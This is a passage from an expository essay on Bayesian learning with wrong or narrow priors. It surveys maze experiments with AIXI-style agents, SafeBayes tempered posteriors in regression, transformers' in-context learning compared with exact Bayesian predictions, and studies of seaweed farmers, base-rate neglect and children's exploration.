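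With the correct base rate, the person would learn the truth, because the model with ability 0.2 would then be exactly right at every effort. An error of 0.001 in the base rate has the same long-run effect as an error of 0.01, but effort has to fall further before the wrong ability fits better. Frick, Iijima and Ishii prove that arbitrarily small errors can have this effect when learning slows as the agent becomes certain. With more than two possible abilities, the person in this example ends up certain of the highest one, whatever their true ability is.

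## Computer experiments with Bayesian learners

The theorems about acting agents mostly describe where beliefs and actions end up after infinitely many steps. A computer experiment can measure how soon a learner fails and how much it loses. The experimenter writes the environment, the prior and the model class, so they know the right answer at every step. But programs need shortcuts that the theorems don't include, and some of the failures below come from those shortcuts rather than from Bayes' rule.

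### Searching a maze with two model classes

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran an early test of how the model class affects a Bayesian agent's behaviour. Apart from one earlier implementation of AIXI, they knew of no other non-trivial experiments with agents of this kind. Their agent searches a maze on a 10×10 grid for a "dispenser", a tile that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent is on it. The agent loses 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so it can recognise the dispenser only by receiving the reward.

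The same agent ran with two model classes:

- *Narrow*: the agent knows the layout of the maze, the payout probability and that there is exactly one dispenser. It has one model for each place the dispenser could be, all with equal weight.
- *Broad*: the agent doesn't know the layout, or how many dispensers there are, where they are or how often they pay. It learns about each tile separately and uses Laplace's rule to estimate how often an open tile pays.

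Over 50 runs with each model class, the agent explored more of the maze with the broad class than with the narrow one. With the narrow class, a single reward ends the agent's search, because only one of its models allows a reward on that tile. With the broad class, a reward on the first visit raises the agent's estimated chance of a reward on that tile from 1/2 to 2/3, but every untried open tile stays at 1/2 and might give rewards more often. On a quarter of first visits the dispenser gives no reward, and the estimate for its tile falls to 1/3, below that of the untried tiles.

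This effect is clearest in agents that seek information instead of reward. In *AIXIJS*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Aslanides (2016) tested an agent that valued only its expected information gain. After 200 steps, it had visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles with the broad class and 77.2% with the narrow one. Coverage also varied far more between runs with the narrow class, because the agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser and then wandered at random.

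The evidence about reward is contradictory. Aslanides and colleagues report in 2017 that the agent earned significantly more with the broad class, which they attribute to the extra exploration keeping it from getting stuck. The thesis reports that the agent did "considerably worse" with the broad class, because it knew less at the start and kept searching after finding the only dispenser. The paper and the thesis give the same grid size, payout probability, number of runs and planning settings, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal.

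If the dispenser is equally likely to be on any open tile and the agent plans perfectly, no agent can earn more discounted reward on average than a Bayes-optimal agent with the narrow class. So if the broad class did earn more, the reason was either the particular maze or the planner. The result on reward therefore can't count as a general finding about model classes, though the result on exploration seems reliable.

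The planner was weak. Because simulating futures takes a lot of computation, the agent looked only six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision. Its discount factor was 0.99, so those six steps contain about 6% of the discounted future. In the 2017 runs, both versions had largely stopped exploring by about step 150. The narrow agent stops for good when it finds the dispenser. If a tile has given a reward on three of four visits, the broad agent estimates that it gives one 2/3 of the time. An untried tile still has a one in three chance of giving rewards more often than that. Checking it could be worthwhile for an agent that looks far ahead, but an agent that plans six steps ahead has little time to make up the reward it loses by exploring. In a larger 20×20 maze, the broad agent settled on a poor dispenser without having found a better one.

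The planner also affected Thompson sampling, which samples one model at a time from the posterior and acts on it. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, but it did worse in the maze than the Bayes-optimal agent. In the thesis, none of its 50 runs found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. When the sampled location was within six steps, the agent walked there and waited until the next draw, even though four visits without a payout reduce the odds that the dispenser is there by a factor of 256. When the location was farther away, the reward lay beyond the agent's planning horizon. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per action, because planning with one model takes less computation than planning with the whole mixture.

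Other results show that the approximations affect performance. An agent that knew the true maze still received less than the best possible average reward because its planner wasted simulations on plans such as repeatedly stepping left and right. The Bayesian agent did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it did so three-quarters of the time. Aslanides and colleagues suggest that guaranteed rewards let the agent reject models so quickly that too few of those remaining placed a reward within the planner's short horizon to guide it.

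Aslanides also found that two agents attracted to improbable observations collected more reward than the reward-seeking agent, with the same models, prior and planning settings. The dispenser was the only source of randomness in the maze, so these agents tended to stay on it. But the reward-seeking agent should have done at least as well. Giving its planner more than three times as many simulations did not close the gap, and Aslanides does not explain the result.

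In one experiment that required no careful planning, Aslanides gave the agent a version of the dogmatic prior that assigned high probability to the neighbouring tiles being traps, with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was 1 per step, so the agent waited there for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps.

### Overfitting in a simple regression

Both of the agent's model classes could describe the true maze. Grünwald and van Ommen studied a class that leaves out the truth because of one wrong assumption about noise. Their learner predicts an outcome $Y$ from up to 50 inputs, and only the first four matter:

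$$Y = 0.1\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) + \text{noise}.$$

A fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On tails, the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve and the noise has variance 1/20. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome are exactly zero. The learner's models use the first k inputs, with k ranging from 0 to 50, and its prior favours the smaller models. Every model wrongly assumes that the noise variance is the same at every data point. The model closest to the truth uses the four relevant inputs with the right coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. It would predict the average outcome correctly for any inputs.

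In control runs with equal noise everywhere, ordinary Bayesian learning found this model. With the easy points included, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs, which fitted the noise. Over 30 runs, the learner's average squared prediction error stayed at about three times the best achievable value until it had seen about 100 points. The learner also underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 inputs than with 50. In the control runs, the extra 50 inputs made almost no difference.

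The easy points do harm, even though they lie exactly on the right line, because all the models quickly learn to predict zero when every input is zero, while the overfitted ones make different predictions elsewhere. A mixture of many overfitted models therefore makes a sharp prediction at zero and a spread-out prediction everywhere else. This resembles the true pattern of noise, which no single model in the class can represent. The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the model closest to the truth, even though all the models in the mixture are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, and it can happen only when the model class isn't convex.

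The regret bound still holds in these simulations. After $n$ points, the learner's expected log loss exceeds the closest model's by at most about $3\ln n$ nats, which is roughly 14 nats for 100 points, plus a constant. But the learner's task was to predict with small squared error. A nearly optimal log loss means a nearly optimal squared error for any single model in this class, but not for a mixture of them.

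Their remedy is a *tempered* posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_\eta(M) \propto w_0(M)\,P_M(\text{data})^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner keeps its prior whatever the data. For the agent with two candidate coins, 0.2 and 0.8, each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 by four under Bayes' rule. With $\eta = 1/2$ each head only doubles them, so the data count half as much against the prior. In the regression, models that gain their advantage by fitting noise are then less likely to overcome a low prior weight.

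The best $\eta$ depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald's method, *SafeBayes*, chooses it from the data as follows:

1. Take a list of values for $\eta$. In the main regression experiments there were 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior from the points so far.
3. Calculate the log loss that each single model would have on the next point, and average these losses using the tempered weights.
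4. Choose the $\eta$ with the smallest total.

A standard Bayesian would score the mixture's prediction in step 3, but Grünwald and van Ommen found that this tends to choose an $\eta$ close to 1 and doesn't solve the problem. The mixture's loss can be lower than the average loss of its models. If the two-coin agent has equal weights and the coin lands heads, the mixture loses 1 bit because it gave heads a probability of 0.5, while the single models lose 2.32 and 0.32 bits, an average of 1.32. The extra 0.32 bits is a penalty for disagreement between the models, and it would be zero if they agreed. In the regression, the overfitted mixture got its low log loss from this disagreement.

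With the easy points included, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points as in the control runs to reach the same accuracy. This is about as good as could be expected, since half the points carried almost no information. When the noise assumption was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian learning.

In another experiment the learner had only the model with all 50 inputs. SafeBayes then did better than ordinary Bayesian learning even when the noise assumption was correct, which surprised Grünwald and van Ommen. They traced this to the prior, under which coefficients were typically much larger than the true ones. When they drew the coefficients from the prior, no other method did better on average than ordinary Bayesian learning, as must be true in theory.

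Grünwald and Langford's earlier proof needed an unrealistically long list of classifiers, whereas the regression in these simulations went wrong with only 50 inputs and 100 data points. The failure persisted under many changes to the design. It was the same for independent inputs and for powers of a single input, and weaker when the easy points were only close to zero. One commonly recommended prior prevented it, but not when the share of easy points was higher. Several standard non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

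Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to tell whether anything similar happens in real data. A simulation with finitely many inputs also can't prove that the learner would never recover, though the longer delay with 100 inputs suggests that it might not recover with infinitely many. In the 2017 journal version, they also show that the standard consistency theorems for misspecified models don't apply to this regression, so the result doesn't contradict them.

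SafeBayes has a convergence theorem, but the theorem assumes that the ratio between the probabilities any two models give an outcome stays below a fixed limit. Models with bell-curve noise have no such limit. The theorem also concerns an average of all the posteriors so far, not the latest one. SafeBayes performs well here, but this is an experimental finding without a proof.

### Training a network to give the Bayesian answer

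In a third kind of experiment, researchers train a neural network to predict sequences, without programming it to use Bayes' rule. They repeatedly draw a task from a known prior, generate a sequence from that task, and train the network to predict each next item with low log loss. They then freeze the network's weights and give it a new sequence, so it can adapt only through the observations in its input. This is called *in-context learning*. Because the prior is known, researchers can compare the network's predictions with the exact Bayesian ones.

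Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set out why the two should be similar. Let $P_{\text{mix}}$ be the predictive distribution under the training prior and $q$ the network's prediction, both given the history $h$. The network's average log loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x \mid h)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log P_{\text{mix}}(x \mid h)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{mix}}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right].$$

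The network can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if the network predicts exactly as the mixture does. So training pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer. But the network may be unable to represent that answer, or training may not find it.

On some tasks, networks come very close to the exact Bayesian prediction. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching of 20 symbols, pair by pair. After $k$ pairs, the Bayesian prediction is $1/(20-k)$ for each symbol not yet used. The network trained on only 100,000 of the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible matchings, so memorising them would not help. The predictions of a *transformer*, a type of network in which each position can use information from any earlier one, had an average KL divergence of about 0.0008 nats from the exact answer. For sequences produced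 by a hidden state that changes over time, the divergence was about 0.0001 nats.

The type of network made a large difference, even with the same tasks and training objective. After seeing 16 pairs of symbols, a transformer recalled the partner of a given symbol every time. A network called Mamba, which compresses the past into a running summary, reached 97.8% accuracy after longer training. An older type, the LSTM, got 0.5%, which is chance level.

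Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether a transformer could also weigh one class of models against another. They used 16 symbols in a circle. Half the sequences came from a random rotation, which moves every symbol by the same number of places, and half from an arbitrary one-to-one matching. The first pair of matched symbols fits both classes equally well, so the weight on rotations stays at 0.5. The rotation that fits the first pair predicts the second with certainty, while an arbitrary matching gives that same second pair a probability of 1/15. If the second pair fits the rotation, the weight on rotations therefore rises to 15/16. A third fitting pair raises it to 210/211.

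A network learned this when the symbols kept their meanings from one sequence to the next. Dalal and colleagues also relabeled the symbols in every sequence, with a key at the start to show their order. The errors in the table are average differences between the entropy of the network's predictions and that of the exact ones. A prediction's entropy is the average log loss it would have if its probabilities were correct.

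| Labels | Parameters in the network | Average error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every sequence | 2.8 million | 0.12 |
| Same in every sequence | 152 million | 0.005 |
| New in every sequence, with a key | 2.8 million | 1.28 |
| New in every sequence, with a key | 316 million | 1.17 |

Relabelling changes only the names in the Bayesian answer. But the network only learned to rule out symbols already used, and never to expect a rotation. Its predictions were like those of an agent with zero prior weight on rotations, although half the network's training sequences came from them. Training a network of 25 million parameters for more than three times as long didn't help.

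The difficulty was in combining two steps. A network could learn to read the key perfectly, but when it had to read the key and then shift the symbol, it was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. On matchings that swap symbols in pairs, where it only has to use the rule that if A goes to B, then B goes to A, the error was 0.009 bits even with new labels in every sequence. So the training prior doesn't determine which of its models the network will learn to use.

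### Which prior does the network follow?

In these experiments the network was always training on new tasks. If the training tasks come from a short list instead, the network's predictions can be compared with those of two different Bayesians. Suppose a network has trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and then sees a new coin land heads 60 times in 100 flips. A Bayesian whose prior allows only the two training biases is almost certain that the coin's bias is 0.8, and predicts heads with probability 0.8. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over all biases uses Laplace's rule and predicts heads with probability 0.598. The Bayesian with the two-bias prior does better on the training coins, while the one with the uniform prior does better on most new coins.

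Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for linear regression with eight coefficients in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each training task was a fixed set of coefficients from a list, and the network saw up to 16 noisy examples of it. One benchmark was the Bayesian prediction with equal prior weight on each listed task. The other was ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated coefficients towards zero and is the Bayesian prediction if the prior on the coefficients is a bell curve.

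With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the network followed the training prior, doing well on the listed tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved away from the training-prior answer and towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data for the same tasks brought the network closer to the training-prior answer, while above it, more data brought the network closer to ridge regression.

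They call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network no longer follows the distribution it trained on. It does not fully minimise its training loss, so it can solve tasks that the training prior excludes. But its answers are still close to Bayesian ones for a broader prior. Anyone who claims that a network is or isn't Bayesian therefore needs to specify the prior.

Later work disputes whether the general solution lasts. The training-prior answer has the lowest possible training loss for any finite list of tasks, so a perfectly trained network would reach it. With a long list, the two benchmarks make similar predictions, and training pushes the network only weakly towards the training-prior answer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks kept moving towards this memorising solution over 100,000 training steps, even in conditions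 where they continued to generalise. In runs with 256 and 512 tasks, they approached it faster than they approached the general solution. The paper concludes that, with enough training, networks would probably end up memorising at every number of tasks it examined, and presents this as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) supports this view with a theory for documents generated from a list of topics. A specialised Bayesian predictor uses the list of topics, while a general one uses the "add-one" rule, which extends Laplace's rule to many outcomes. Above a certain number of topics, the general solution appears first during training and is stable for a while before the specialised solution replaces it. The general phase lasts longer when there are more topics.

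By contrast, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical number of tasks above which a network keeps the general solution permanently. An estimate of that number based on the training time needed to memorise, which appears to grow without limit as the number of tasks approaches the critical value, agrees with one based on how much better the network predicts each training task than the general solution does.

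Finite training runs cannot settle which view is right, because a very slow change looks the same as no change. Raventós and colleagues trained some small networks for as long as two million steps and saw no switch above their threshold, but their longest task lists were much longer than 512. The views differ less in practice, since under all of them a network trained on more varied tasks will follow the broader prior for longer.

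Networks can generalize beyond the range of their training tasks as well as fill gaps within it. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task corresponds to a direction in space, and the training tasks cover directions up to some maximum angle from a reference direction. With enough tasks but a small maximum angle, networks did well on new tasks within the training range but badly on tasks at 175 degrees, almost opposite the reference direction. Once the maximum training angle reached about 120 degrees, they did well at 175 degrees too. This change occurred at the same angle in networks with more layers.

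A Bayesian learner with the training prior could not succeed at 175 degrees, because that prior gives zero weight to every direction outside the training range. The learner would settle on directions at least 55 degrees away from the right one. The network succeeds here by departing from the Bayesian answer, but the results with a narrow training range show that this departure doesn't reliably help.

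### Testing for Bayesian learning without knowing the prior

Nobody knows what prior, if any, a large language model gets from its training text, so an experimenter can't calculate the right predictions. Dalal and colleagues gave such models their own matching tasks and found that the predictions changed in the right direction, but the errors were about 55 times as large as those of a network trained for the purpose. They could see only the models' five most probable answers or a few samples, so they treat the figure as rough.

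One can instead test a property that all exchangeable priors share. Under such a prior, the current probability of heads equals the expected probability after one more flip. For example, after six heads in ten flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 7/12. Another head would raise this to 8/13, and a tail would lower it to 7/13. The average of these two values, weighted by the chances of a head and a tail, is $\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{13} + \frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{7}{13} = \frac{7}{12}$. A sequence of predictions with this property is called a *martingale*.

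*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests language models for the martingale property by checking whether their predictions drift as they generate more data. In the natural-language version, a model read 100 observations about an invented disease and then generated 50 more from its own predictions. The experimenters repeated this 80 times and compared the drift with the range of results from a reference model that is Bayesian by construction. They found violations of the martingale property in language models of the time. The test is fair only if the model can't distinguish the data it received from the data it generated, so the experimenters used GPT-4 in only some of the experiments.

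A failed martingale test rules out every exchangeable prior at once, which no comparison with a single benchmark could do. It does not rule out every prior, because any rule for predicting the next observation defines a distribution over sequences. Ordinary training text contains many lists in which the order carries information, and a model trained on it may treat a list of patients or coin flips the same way. The failure shows that the model isn't doing the analysis the experimenter intended, in which order is irrelevant.

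## Experiments with people

Researchers can't directly observe a person's prior, or a language model's. By Molavi's result, almost any beliefs fit Bayes' rule under some false model of the evidence, so seeing that people fail to learn gives little indication of why. They may give the right model no weight or very little, ignore the relevant part of their data, or update by a rule other than Bayes'. The most informative studies change one thing at a time, such as the data people see or what they know at the start, to test which changes help them learn.

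### Learning through noticing

*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) models a farmer who makes too many choices to keep track of them all. The yield may depend on many inputs, such as the time of planting or the distance between plants. The farmer gives each input $j$ a prior probability $\pi_j$, strictly between 0 and 1, of affecting the yield. Attending to an input has a cost $e$ per season. A farmer who attends to an input chooses its level and remembers it. If the farmer ignores the input, its level varies at random from plot to plot, and the farmer later remembers each plot's yield but not the input's level there.

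Suppose there are two seasons, attention costs 1 per season, and the farmer thinks that if an input matters, its best level earns 21 more than a random one. Attending in the first season costs 1 and brings no gain, because the farmer doesn't yet know which level is best. In the second season it brings a net gain of 20 with probability $\pi$. The farmer therefore attends only if $\pi$ is above 0.05. A farmer with $\pi = 0.04$ never attends to the input, so $\pi$ stays at 0.04, even if the best level would have earned 1,000 more. Hanna and colleagues prove that such losses have no upper limit, and that the farmer can go wrong only on inputs ignored in the first season.

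The farmer has the same kind of self-confirming belief as the agent that never opened the door. The agent had no data about the other side, but the farmer varies the input at random every season and doesn't use the resulting data. Telling the farmer which input level did best, and how well it did, can therefore correct the mistake without any new data.

The model also implies that farmers are more likely to overlook an input that matters when a technology has more inputs. If each input matters with probability 0.2, and the farmer recognises nine in ten of those that matter, the chance of overlooking at least one is 18% with 10 inputs and 64% with 50. Experience with an older technology can also direct attention to the wrong inputs. Hanna and colleagues cite farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors and put blankets over the engines in cold weather but didn't clean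 the air filters.

### The seaweed experiment

Hanna and colleagues tested the model in Nusa Penida, an Indonesian district where people have grown seaweed since the early 1980s. Farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, attach them to lines in shallow water, and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. The researchers drew a random sample of 500 from a census of about 2,706 farmers and surveyed 489 of them. These farmers had grown seaweed for 18 years on average, but 86% could not say how large their pods usually were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Only 1 or 2% could not answer similar questions about the distance between lines or the best distance between pods.

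The researchers then ran trials with 117 randomly chosen farmers, using about ten lines on one of each farmer's own plots:

- *Sort* (65 farmers): the farmer cut pods as usual, and field staff sorted them into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines.
- *Weight* (52 farmers): the staff planted pods of set weights, mostly between 90 and 210 grams, and compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres.

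Another 115 farmers formed a comparison group and carried on as usual, according to J-PAL's summary of the study, *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*.

| Change in pod size | Median estimated gain in income |
|---|---|
| Sort: from the farmer's average to the best size | 7.1% |
| Sort: from the worst size to the best | 23.3% |
| Weight: from the farmer's average to the best size | 37.9% |

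Nearly all the farmers had an opinion about spacing. For 80% of those in the weight group, the best spacing was 15 centimetres, which most of them already used. So the farmers had done badly on size, the input they hadn't noticed, despite doing well on spacing. The income figures are projected from the trial yields and assume that prices and other farming methods stay the same. Choosing the best size after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the gain, although each trial used about 300 pods.

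The farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they could see all the raw results. The staff surveyed them after the trials and then gave each one a table of returns from different pod sizes on his or her own plot. They pointed out the best size and how far it was from the farmer's usual one. About two months later, they surveyed the farmers again. The table shows changes since the start of the study relative to the comparison group, with standard errors in brackets.

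| Outcome | After the trial | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pod size, both trial groups | −2.1 g (4.4) | +7.0 g (4.1) |
| Pod size, sort group | +3.9 g (4.5) | +10.9 g (4.4) |
| Pod size, weight group | −9.3 g (6.6) | +2.2 g (5.8) |
| Share reporting a changed technique | +7 points (6) | +16 points (7) |

The trial alone had no detectable effect. The 7-gram increase after the summary is about 7% of a pod and only weakly significant. The evidence is stronger for the 9-gram difference between the two surveys (p = 0.003), but the difference in reported changes could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The average change in pod size also misses some correct responses, because about 30% of the sort group learned that their smallest pods did best and so had no reason to increase pod size. Neither the trial nor the summary changed the distance between pods, where there was little to improve.

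### Why the farmers had not learned

Lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the sort trial used only sizes that the farmers were already planting, and some of those did much better than others. But the larger gains in the weight group suggest that the farmers would also have benefited from trying new sizes. The farmers could probably tell the sizes apart, since the range on a typical plot in the sort group was about 39 grams, a third of the average pod, and people can detect differences in weight of about 2%. Difficulty with numbers doesn't fit well either, since the same farmers had found a good spacing.

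If the farmers had never thought about pod size, a trial in which staff sorted their pods by size should have been enough to make them think about it. A farmer who was certain that size made no difference would have attributed the pattern in the summary to chance. So the farmers who responded either had already given some weight to the possibility that size mattered, or adopted a new model in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't describe. Most of the farmers in the trials reported no change, and they may have given that possibility zero weight.

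A small prior combined with the effort that attention takes fits the results best, but the prior may have to be very small. In the two-season example, the farmer looks if $\pi$ is above 0.05. With a hundred more seasons in which to use the discovery, the threshold falls to 0.0005. Farmers who harvest several times a year must therefore have thought pod size extremely unlikely to matter, or given little thought to later harvests.

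The summary was also advice. Before the trials, about 10% of farmers said they would change their methods on the recommendation of a government or charity, while about 40% said they would do so because of results on other plots. This suggests that the farmers weren't just following instructions. But no group received the recommendation without the data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the data. The farmers also knew a summary was coming, which gave them less reason to work out the results themselves.

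### When true information makes learning harder

The seaweed farmers already held their beliefs when they were studied, but in a laboratory, experimenters can give one group information that tends to produce a wrong model and withhold it from another. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel did this in *Mental Models and Learning* (2024) with a problem about 100 projects, of which 15 are successes and 85 are failures. A computer picks one at random and tests it, and the test is right 80% of the time. On average, 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures would test positive, so a project that tests positive has a 12/29, or 41%, chance of being a success. Many people answer 80%, which ignores how rare successes are. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*.

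The main experiment had 128 students, half of whom knew the two numbers. The others knew only that there were some successes and some failures and that a test would give a signal. In each of 200 rounds, everyone saw the test result and the outcome, along with an on-screen record of all past rounds. Esponda and colleagues also ran versions with other participants, who saw a computer message that their first answer was wrong or a running table of how often each outcome had followed each test result.

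| Average answer after 200 rounds (correct: 41%) | Knew the numbers | Didn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 54% | 46% |
| Computer said the first answer was wrong | 43% | |
| Running table of frequencies | 44% | 41% |

Of the students who knew the numbers, 56% began by neglecting the base rate completely and 5% gave the correct answers. After 200 rounds, 34% were still within ten points of complete neglect. The difference between the two groups disappears if the students who began with complete neglect are excluded.

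The students' first answer was a mistake in reasoning, not the result of an unusual prior. By probability theory, anyone who accepts the two numbers must answer 41%, and a Bayesian who used those numbers correctly could not expect true information to make later predictions worse. But the students might still have learned from the outcomes as a Bayesian would, starting from a strong belief in 80%.

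In 200 rounds, a student would typically see about 59 positive tests, about 24 of them successes. That record is about three billion times as probable if the success rate is 41% as it is if the rate is 80%. A student who gave 41% a prior weight of one in a million and used the whole record would have ended up almost certain of it. Students who stayed at 80% must have given 41% a prior weight far below one in a million, or made little use of the record.

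Esponda and colleagues found evidence that people neglected the record. In another version, participants could fix their answers for all the remaining rounds, though this didn't let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't, and 4% saw all 200, compared with 31%. Some people who knew the numbers may have fixed their answers early because they needed less data, so the round in which they did this isn't a pure measure of attention.

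To separate confidence from attention, Esponda and colleagues fitted a model in which a person's estimate after $n$ observations is

$$\frac{\eta\,p_0 + \sigma n f}{\eta + \sigma n}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting estimate, $f$ is the observed frequency and $\sigma$ is the share of the data that the person uses. When $\sigma = 1$, this is Carnap's rule with $\eta$ in place of λ. For positive tests, the best-fitting values were $\eta = 4.2$ and $\sigma = 0.10$ for people who knew the numbers, and $\eta = 2.2$ and $\sigma = 0.18$ for those who didn't. People who knew the numbers thus learned as if they had counted about 6 of their 59 positive tests. These estimates assume that everyone who saw the running table used all the data. They also describe averages, which combine people who learned the right answer with people who never moved from their starting estimate.

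The message that an answer was wrong gave no hint of the right one, yet it brought the average answer almost to 41%. People could evidently learn from the record once they doubted their first answer. This doesn't show whether they had initially given 41% a low probability or none. Someone confident in 80% but not certain of it could respond to the message by Bayes' rule, while someone certain of it had given the message zero probability and would need a new model. In the main experiment, Esponda and colleagues saw beliefs change both gradually and in sudden jumps. The jumps would fit theories in which people keep a model until the evidence against it passes some threshold, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

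Some students learned why they had been wrong. Esponda and colleagues first gave everyone enough processed feedback to bring nearly all of them close to the correct answers. They then gave both groups the numbers for a new problem, with 95 successes in 100 and a test that was right 85% of the time. Of those who had known the original numbers, 25% neglected the new base rate, compared with 47% of the others. But their average answer after a negative test was 41%, when the correct answer was 77%.

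The main result also held in a voting task with 130 people in each version. Participants voted for either a sure $6 or an option that paid $10 or nothing and took effect only if a computer also voted for it. The computer voted for this option only when it would pay $10, so participants could never lose money by voting for it. After 99 rounds, 57% of those who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who didn't. When the experimenters described the options in a more complicated way, people who knew the rules were less confident at first, and the gap narrowed, with 70% choosing correctly compared with 73%. This supports the view that confidence in the first answer hinders learning, rather than the information itself.

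### Learning traps

In those laboratory tasks, people saw the same kind of feedback whatever they chose. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, instead studied tasks in which people see only the results of the options they try. They call a stable false belief that survives extensive experience a *learning trap*. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes an older example, the "hot stove effect", where someone wrongly judges an option to be bad, avoids it, and so never discovers the mistake.

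Conference slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe a version of their newer trap, which involves two features. People repeatedly decide whether to open a package. Opening a blue square loses a point, opening any other package earns one, and leaving a package closed earns nothing. Someone who concludes that blue packages are bad will never open a blue circle and discover the mistake. Most people attended to one feature when they saw the contents of only the packages they opened, but to both when they saw the contents of every package. So people were able to learn a rule with two features, but those who saw only what they opened lacked the evidence. Rich and Gureckis report that people still fell into the trap despite several measures that should have helped them avoid it.

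*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) repeated the experiment with 42 adults online. Participants saw 16 blocks, each black or white with either spots or stripes. Three of the four kinds were "zaffs", which earned participants a star when placed on a special machine, while the fourth kind lost them two stars. At the end, 10% classified all four kinds correctly, and 69% followed a rule based on one feature, such as treating all white blocks as bad when only the white striped ones were.

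Avoiding a doubtful block can be reasonable. Suppose an untried kind of block has, in someone's view, probability $p$ of being a zaff. Each kind appears four times, so trying it once and continuing only if it works has an expected gain of $4p - 2(1-p)$ stars, which is positive if $p$ is above 1/3. Someone who considers only the current block should try it only if $p$ is above 2/3. An adult who avoids the block may therefore think the two-feature rule is unlikely, or may not be looking ahead. As with the door, neither explanation requires that the adult gave the true rule zero prior probability.

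### Do children have different priors?

Liquin and Gopnik then compared 64 children aged 4 to 7 with 45 adults. For each of the first four blocks, participants decided whether to try it, and then also guessed whether it was a zaff before seeing the result.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zaffs tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | 76% | 28.5% | 6% |
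| Average final number of stars or stickers | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

The younger children had about ten times the adults' odds of ending with the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule, and the older children had about three times the adults' odds. But the younger children earned the least, because they kept trying blocks that lost them stickers. Asymptotically optimal agents face the same trade-off. The children's advantage was clear only for the kinds of block they had already seen. On blocks with a new background colour, the differences between age groups were not statistically significant.

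Children and adults made similar guesses, which Liquin and Gopnik take as evidence that the children expected the same results as the adults but were more willing to explore. But a yes-or-no guess is a coarse measure of belief. A child with $p = 0.4$ and an adult with $p = 0.2$ would both guess that a block was bad, though only the child could expect to gain by trying it.

In a further experiment that controlled the evidence, children who saw the kind of evidence adults usually produce learned like adults, and adults who saw the kind children produce learned like children. The adults must therefore have been able to consider the two-feature rule, and the outcomes differed mainly because the data differed. This agrees with the theorems about acting agents, but it doesn't establish why the children explored more.

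When experimenters choose the evidence, exploration can't explain a difference between learners. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, showed 4- and 5-year-olds and adults how objects affected a machine. Sometimes a single object of the right kind activated it, and sometimes it took a combination. According to the blog Stochastic Scientist (2014), adults tended to assume that each object worked independently, even when the evidence suggested otherwise, while children more readily accepted that a combination was needed.

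A difference in priors could produce this result. Suppose an adult gives the combination rule a prior probability of 0.02 and a child gives it 0.3. Evidence that favours the rule by ten to one raises the adult's probability to 0.17 and the child's to 0.81. As with the alternating coin, more evidence of the same kind would help distinguish a low prior from a missing model. Evidence that favours the rule by a thousand to one would raise this adult's probability to 0.95.

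An adult with a strong prior against combinations can follow Bayes' rule as closely as a child does, and will do better with machines that need only one object. Medical Xpress (2014) nevertheless reported the finding as confirmation that young children instinctively follow Bayesian logic. In the same report, Lucas asks whether children just lack adults' preconceptions or learn more flexibly. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) considers both possibilities and adds that younger minds' greater flexibility may make them less efficient.

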